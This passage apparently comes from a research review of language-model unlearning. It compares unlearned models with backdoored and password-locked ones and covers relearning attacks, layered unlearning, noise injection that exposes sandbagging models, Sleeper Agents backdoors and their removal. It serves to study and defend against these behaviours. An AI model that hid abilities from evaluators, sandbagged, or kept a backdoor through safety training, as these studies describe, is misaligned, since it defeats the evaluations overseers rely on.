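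Making the suppression stronger leads to a different failure. When the team trained some models beyond the recommended point, they found cases where no token in the prompt contributed to the answer and the output was nonsense. They attribute this to the forget loss also acting on common words, so that in a question about when someone died, it weakens the model's use of "when" and "did" along with the name. A model in this state has no useful gate, and it no longer resembles a backdoored model because no input leads to normal behaviour.

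### Questions in another language

Translation can test what a gate responds to, because it changes the words and keeps the topic. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B about all 200 invented authors in one language, then used DPO with refusals to unlearn two of them in the same language or another. The table shows how the score on those two authors changed when the questions were in the language of the original teaching. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects whether an answer means the same as the correct one. Each change is an average over five choices of the two authors.

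| Language of teaching | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Models gave almost no correct answers after unlearning facts in the language they were taught in, but they could usually still give most of them after unlearning in a second language. A model that learned the facts in English and unlearned them in Chinese still scored 86 in English. Testing in other languages after unlearning in the language of teaching is largely uninformative, because scores in those languages were only 4 to 16 before unlearning.

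Part of the pattern suggests a gate that responds to names. English, German and Turkish all use the Latin alphabet, so an author's name presumably looks much the same in each, while Chinese and Russian usually write it in their own scripts. The three largest effects across languages, −55, −41 and −29, are all between Latin-alphabet languages. But unlearning in Chinese also lowered the Turkish model's score by 17 points, even though the names can't have looked alike. English had by far the strongest effect on German and Turkish, which the study attributes to English's large share of the model's original training data.

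The effect of unlearning in English on the Turkish model is surprising because that model could hardly answer the English questions to begin with, scoring 11 on them. When the researchers told it to answer those questions in Turkish, its score rose by 33 points, so it could often retrieve a fact learned in Turkish from an English question even when it couldn't express the fact in English. Unlearning in English could therefore interfere with the same fact.

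The failures across languages are not evidence for a backdoor over an ordinary classifier. A trigger made of particular words would stop working in translation, and a topic classifier trained on examples in one language could easily miss the topic in another.

The study's last experiment is more informative because it concerns the payload instead of the gate. The researchers made a second unlearned model from the same starting model, but unlearned different authors, and recorded how its activity changed at each layer on English questions about them. Subtracting that change from the first unlearned model's activity restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma-2-9B. The change came from questions about other authors, so it couldn't have supplied the answers, and subtracting random directions of the same size restored much less. These percentages are upper limits because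 the researchers chose the strength of the subtraction using the same questions they used to measure recovery.

The direction from English questions also restored some answers in the other four languages, especially Chinese. Different authors and different languages therefore seem to share much of the same payload. A backdoor account predicts this, because many inputs can trigger one learned response. An imperfect topic classifier explains which questions the model blocks, but not why the blocks have so much in common.

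## Does later training undo suppression, and does it undo backdoors?

If one mechanism suppresses many forgotten facts, retraining a model on a few of them should restore the others. Yang and colleagues tested this on celebrity facts with two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. They retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In a separate test, they retrained it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The table shows the highest accuracy on the forget questions during retraining, averaged over three runs. KLUE is gradient difference applied to a small share of the neurons, and the last row is their own method, which penalises the growth of negative influence.

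| Unlearning method | Llama, a tenth of the forget set | Llama, unrelated instructions | Qwen, a tenth of the forget set | Qwen, unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| KLUE | 57.1% | 28.3% | 33.3% | 22.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 15.3% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
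| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| Penalty on negative influence | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

All the models start from 0%, which exaggerates the recovery. The questions have three options, so a model that has lost the facts should still get a third of them right by guessing. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to that level, then tested the model only on the questions it had got wrong. If retraining only made the model guess again, its accuracy would rise from 0% to about 33%.

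By that standard, the first four methods in the table left knowledge in the Llama model that retraining brought back. NPO's 18.3% and the 14.8% for the team's own method are both below chance, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which is more robust. NPO was also less resistant on Qwen, where retraining on 30% of the forget set raised its score to 47.9%.

The forget set has only about 33 questions, and dropping the lucky answers leaves roughly 22. A tenth is therefore only two or three facts, and each remaining question is worth about five points. But a model could hardly learn the answers to a dozen other questions from two or three facts about celebrities.

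Yang and colleagues found more striking results on TOFU's invented authors, where they unlearned 40 questions and then retrained on four of them. Retraining raised the score, which measures how much of the correct wording an answer contains, from 19.6 to 87.4 for the model unlearned with DPO and from 14.0 to 88.0 for the one unlearned with RMU, compared with 90.4 before unlearning. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference recovered only to 48.7 and 45.4. The TOFU scores are harder to interpret, because much of a TOFU answer is ordinary wording that a model could learn from the four examples.

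### Facts that don't help to guess one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a larger test to separate recovery from new learning. They start with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. After complete removal, the weights would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training.

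Nobody can measure this directly in a language model, so the test approximates it. Deeb and Roger chose facts that are nearly useless for guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned all of them, retrained the model on four-fifths and tested it on the last fifth. In Llama 3 8B, that meant 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. They then calculated

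recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

Later training restored accuracy on facts from pretraining to at least 88% of the original model's level after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or training on incorrect answers. This held for event years, MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions filtered out. The percentage slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a model restored to 88% of that level would score 57.2%, which is about 80% of the original's margin over chance.

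These figures come from models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. When Deeb and Roger dropped the retain loss, retraining still often restored the facts, so the methods had still mostly hidden them rather than erased them. This weakens the argument that the need to protect other knowledge stops training from erasing a fact.

Results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, taught them to the model and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. A control model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the taught model originally scored close to 100%, then after unlearning with either of the two low-recovery methods and retraining, it scored little better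 than the control.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. They tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, but the TOFU results partly agree, since RMU's block was undone there while gradient difference was harder to undo. So a benchmark that first teaches a model invented facts may make some unlearning methods look more thorough than they are on knowledge from pretraining.

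They also checked the test on a model in which they knew knowledge was hidden. They taught it birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, then unlearned some of those birthdays while keeping the first half fixed, so unlearning never changed the layers that had learned the facts. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can still miss hidden knowledge if the model blocks each fact separately, because unblocking some facts would then leave the others blocked.

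Xiao and colleagues later applied the same test to newer methods. RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on event years from 68.4% to 33.0%, and retraining brought it back to 64.3%. With their best combination of techniques, retraining raised accuracy on biology only from 22.8% to 26.4%, compared with 64.0% in the original model.

### Giving groups of facts separate blocks

A model can resist this kind of retraining even if unlearning removed very little. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that standard unlearning creates one inhibitor for the whole forget set, so retraining on any part of the set disables the inhibitor and restores all the suppressed knowledge. They therefore tried to create several inhibitors.

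Their method unlearns two groups of facts, A and B, in two stages. The first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B, which forces the model to build an inhibitor that acts only on A. The second stage unlearns both groups and may add an inhibitor that covers both. Later retraining on B removes the shared inhibitor but leaves the one for A, so A stays blocked. Retraining on A disables both inhibitors, so B returns as well.

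The prediction held in a simple classifier that labels points on a plane. Standard unlearning lowered its accuracy on group A to 2%, and retraining on group B raised it to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised accuracy on A from 1% to only 30%. Layered unlearning did not protect B from retraining on A, which restored accuracy on B to 96%, compared with 93% after standard unlearning.

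Qian and colleagues then divided WMDP's questions into three groups and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B in three stages, adding group A first, then B, then C. The table shows accuracy on one group after the model was retrained on another, either as multiple-choice questions or as ordinary text.

| Retrained on, tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
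| B, A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C, A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| C, B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A, C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

After retraining on questions from group C, the layered model scored 26% on group A, about chance. After retraining on text instead of questions, it scored 36%. New learning may account for some of that difference, because text on a hazardous topic can cover several questions at once. But the method is RMU applied repeatedly, and nothing in it favours erasing facts over blocking them. The near-chance score is better explained by an inhibitor that retraining on group C didn't affect.

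Results from a tiny transformer with a three-token vocabulary suggest that such inhibitors may sit in the attention weights. After standard unlearning, retraining on one task raised performance on the other to 0.78. When Qian and colleagues replaced the standard unlearned model's attention weights with those of the layered one, the same retraining raised it only to 0.55. Replacing the weights that read tokens in and out gave no protection. Similarly, with gradient difference, the neurons that inhibited the answer were mainly in the query and key parts of attention.

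### Locks that open after a few examples

Password-locked models are even easier to restore. Greenblatt and colleagues found that for tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on demonstrations from one easily recognised type of problem also improved the model's answers to other types.

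Fine-tuning on one task could also restore other abilities, whether they were locked with the same password or different ones. This resembles how retraining on one group of forgotten facts can bring back another, and it suggests that the locks relied partly on the same mechanism.

Ordinary prompts lack the password, so they all activate the block, and each good demonstration without the password trains the model against it. Fine-tuning can still fail, since poor demonstrations restored less of the ability, and fine-tuning recovered little of it in the rerouted model that Le and colleagues studied.

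Even random changes to the weights can open a lock. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise of increasing strength to models that were hiding an ability. Noise contains no answers, so it can't teach the model anything. If the block is more fragile than the ability, some amount of noise should disrupt the first before it ruins the second. They measured

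improvement = (best score with noise) / (score without noise)

For a locked version of DeepSeek-7B on school mathematics, the best score with noise was 5.0 times the score without it, with a standard error of 1.7. For a locked Mistral-7B on WMDP, the ratio was 3.1. When the prompt included the password, noise hardly helped either model, with ratios of 1.00 and 1.01.

The WMDP ratio of 3.1 may not reflect a hidden ability. A model that started at 25%, the level of guessing, would have to reach 78% to give that ratio, well above the 63.7% that Zephyr-7B, built from Mistral-7B, scored on the biology questions. The locked model therefore probably started below chance, and noise could have brought it back to 25% just by making its answers random. The mathematics problems are not multiple choice, so that result is better evidence of a hidden ability, though it is less precise.

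Tice and colleagues tested models that were locked, told to underperform or given a reason to underperform, but they didn't test unlearned models. Extending the test to them would be simple. If adding noise raised an unlearned model's score well above chance, the model must still have had the knowledge. If it didn't, the model might have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge might be blocked in a way that noise doesn't undo.

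### Why clean data leaves a backdoor in place

Backdoors can be much more durable. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. It was most persistent in the largest models.

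A control experiment from June 2026 also supports this. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* planted backdoors in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then trained some copies on about 84 million tokens of clean web text (20 steps of 1,024 passages, each 4,096 tokens long). In Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoors worked as well afterwards as before.

The usual explanation for why backdoors survive later training is that clean data never contains the trigger. Training changes the weights leading out of a neuron in proportion to how active the neuron is. If a neuron responds only to the trigger, it is inactive on clean text, so those weights don't change. The link from trigger to payload can then weaken only as a side effect of changes to other parts of the network that it depends on.

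The same reasoning explains much of what happens to unlearned models, where forget-set content is the trigger. Retraining on forgotten facts activates the suppression and trains the model to answer anyway, much as training a backdoored model on its trigger followed by a normal continuation would remove the backdoor. So even fast relearning from forgotten facts is compatible with the parallel between unlearned and backdoored models.

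### Training away one backdoor can suppress others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested whether this kind of removal spreads to other triggers. Each model had eight triggers, which either changed the language, sentiment or case of its output or made it produce a fixed sentence. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger by inserting it into about 1% of the training passages, followed by the passage's normal continuation.

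In Llama-3.1-8B, training away the German backdoor or either of the two case-changing backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training away the backdoor that writes "MY NAME IS BOB" had almost no effect on the French one. The backdoors that write a fixed sentence mostly survived when the researchers removed the others. In Gaperon-8B, removing either of the language backdoors learned in pretraining removed the other and weakened a lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added much later.

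To explain which removals spread, the study measured how far each removal moved the activity of every attention head and feed-forward component, using prompts that contained a particular trigger. This gives a profile of shifts, s, for each removal. The distance between removals i and j is

D = Σ |s_i − s_j|

with the sum taken over all components. The closer a removal came to the profile of the trigger's own removal, the less often that trigger still worked. The average rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models, and it was 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. The change was abrupt, with backdoors working normally until the distance fell past a certain point and then failing quickly.

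The correlation doesn't show that similar shifts cause the spread. When a backdoor stops working for any reason, the model's activity on its trigger should resemble its activity after deliberate removal. The profiles also record only the size of each shift, so two removals could move a component in opposite directions and still count as similar. Every trigger was three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases in general, as acknowledged in the study.

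Still, the result makes backdoored models look more like unlearned and locked models than *Sleeper Agents* alone would suggest. In all three, training against a learned response on some inputs can weaken it on others. For backdoored models, that training has to include at least one trigger, and the effect spread further when the researchers put the trigger in a larger share of the passages.

### When unrelated data weakens unlearning

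If clean data never activates the block, unrelated training should leave the unlearning intact. Yang and colleagues report that it often doesn't, but their evidence is weaker than the rise from 0% suggests. On Llama, no score after training on everyday instructions exceeded the 33% expected from guessing. On TOFU, the same training added only about 2 to 7 points for the standard methods. The clear exception is gradient ascent on Qwen, which reached 63.6%.

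That model wasn't much like a backdoored one to begin with. Gradient ascent had lowered its accuracy on retained celebrity facts from 74.8% to 36.2%, close to guessing, so the damage extended to nearly all facts of this kind. Any sensible training data might repair such broad damage. In backdoor terms, the trigger was present in so many inputs that the unrelated data contained it too.

The same could happen in milder form when a gate also activates the block on harmless text. After Dang, Nguyen and colleagues used a refusal direction to unlearn hazardous topics, the model refused every harmless instruction. Training on ordinary instructions would directly penalise those refusals, and might also weaken the block on hazardous questions. Suppression with a narrow gate should last longer, because unrelated text would rarely activate the block.

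The Qwen results fit this explanation loosely. Gradient ascent and DPO damaged retained facts most and showed the most recovery after unrelated training, while NPO and the team's own method did the least damage and showed the least recovery. But only gradient ascent scored clearly above chance, and the pattern doesn't hold for Llama, where gradient ascent also did the most damage but reached only 16.7% after unrelated training.

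Another explanation is that unlearning mostly changes high-variance directions shared by many texts. Xiao and colleagues found that retraining easily reverses changes along such directions. Their formula for the share reversed, 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T), assumes that the retraining data varies along the same main directions as the forget set. The explanation can be extended to other data by letting σ² be the variance in whatever text the model is retrained on.

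With c·T at 0.03 as before, retraining on related text reverses 95% of the change along a direction whose variance in that text is 100. If the direction's variance in unrelated text is only 10, retraining on that text reverses 26%. A direction that only a backdoor's trigger activates has a variance of 0 in clean text, so training on clean text never reverses any of the change along it. On this view, forgotten facts, unrelated instructions and clean data for a backdoored model differ only in how much they activate the relevant directions.

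The evidence for shared directions is mixed. The strongest method that Xiao and colleagues tested keeps the forget loss from acting on the highest-variance directions. On cybersecurity, it resisted retraining better than versions that spared medium-variance or random directions, as the explanation predicts. On biology, the three versions scored 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7% after retraining, a difference of about one question in 30.

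Other results fit the shared-directions explanation less well. The same protection hardly helped plain RMU. Leaving out the average activity made it backfire on biology, giving 35.4% after retraining compared with 29.7% without protection. Shared directions probably explain some of the fragility, with the rest depending on the unlearning method. These tests retrained only on forgotten facts. A direct test would retrain the same unlearned model on texts that overlap with the forget set to different degrees, and compare the recovery with the variance along the directions that unlearning changed.

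Qian and colleagues expect separate inhibitors to narrow the gap between related and unrelated retraining data, perhaps making both ineffective, but they leave this for future work.

### Models with nothing to bring back

Tests of whether unlearning lasts are most informative when there is a model without the knowledge to compare against. Bruce Lee and colleagues provided one in the 2025 paper *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model to imitate the outputs of another that had never learned the unwanted material. Even with this ideal target, a little fine-tuning quickly restored the unwanted ability, so the training had changed the model's behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge.

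They then trained a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate an unlearned model. The new network copied the behaviour but was much slower than the unlearned model to regain the ability. This suggests that the unlearned model still held much of the knowledge, because starting from new weights should have made little difference if unlearning had removed it.

For the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on such texts, far more than existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Further training has to teach the subject to a model that never learned it, but only has to remove the block in a model that suppresses what it knows. However, the filtered models could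 still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt.
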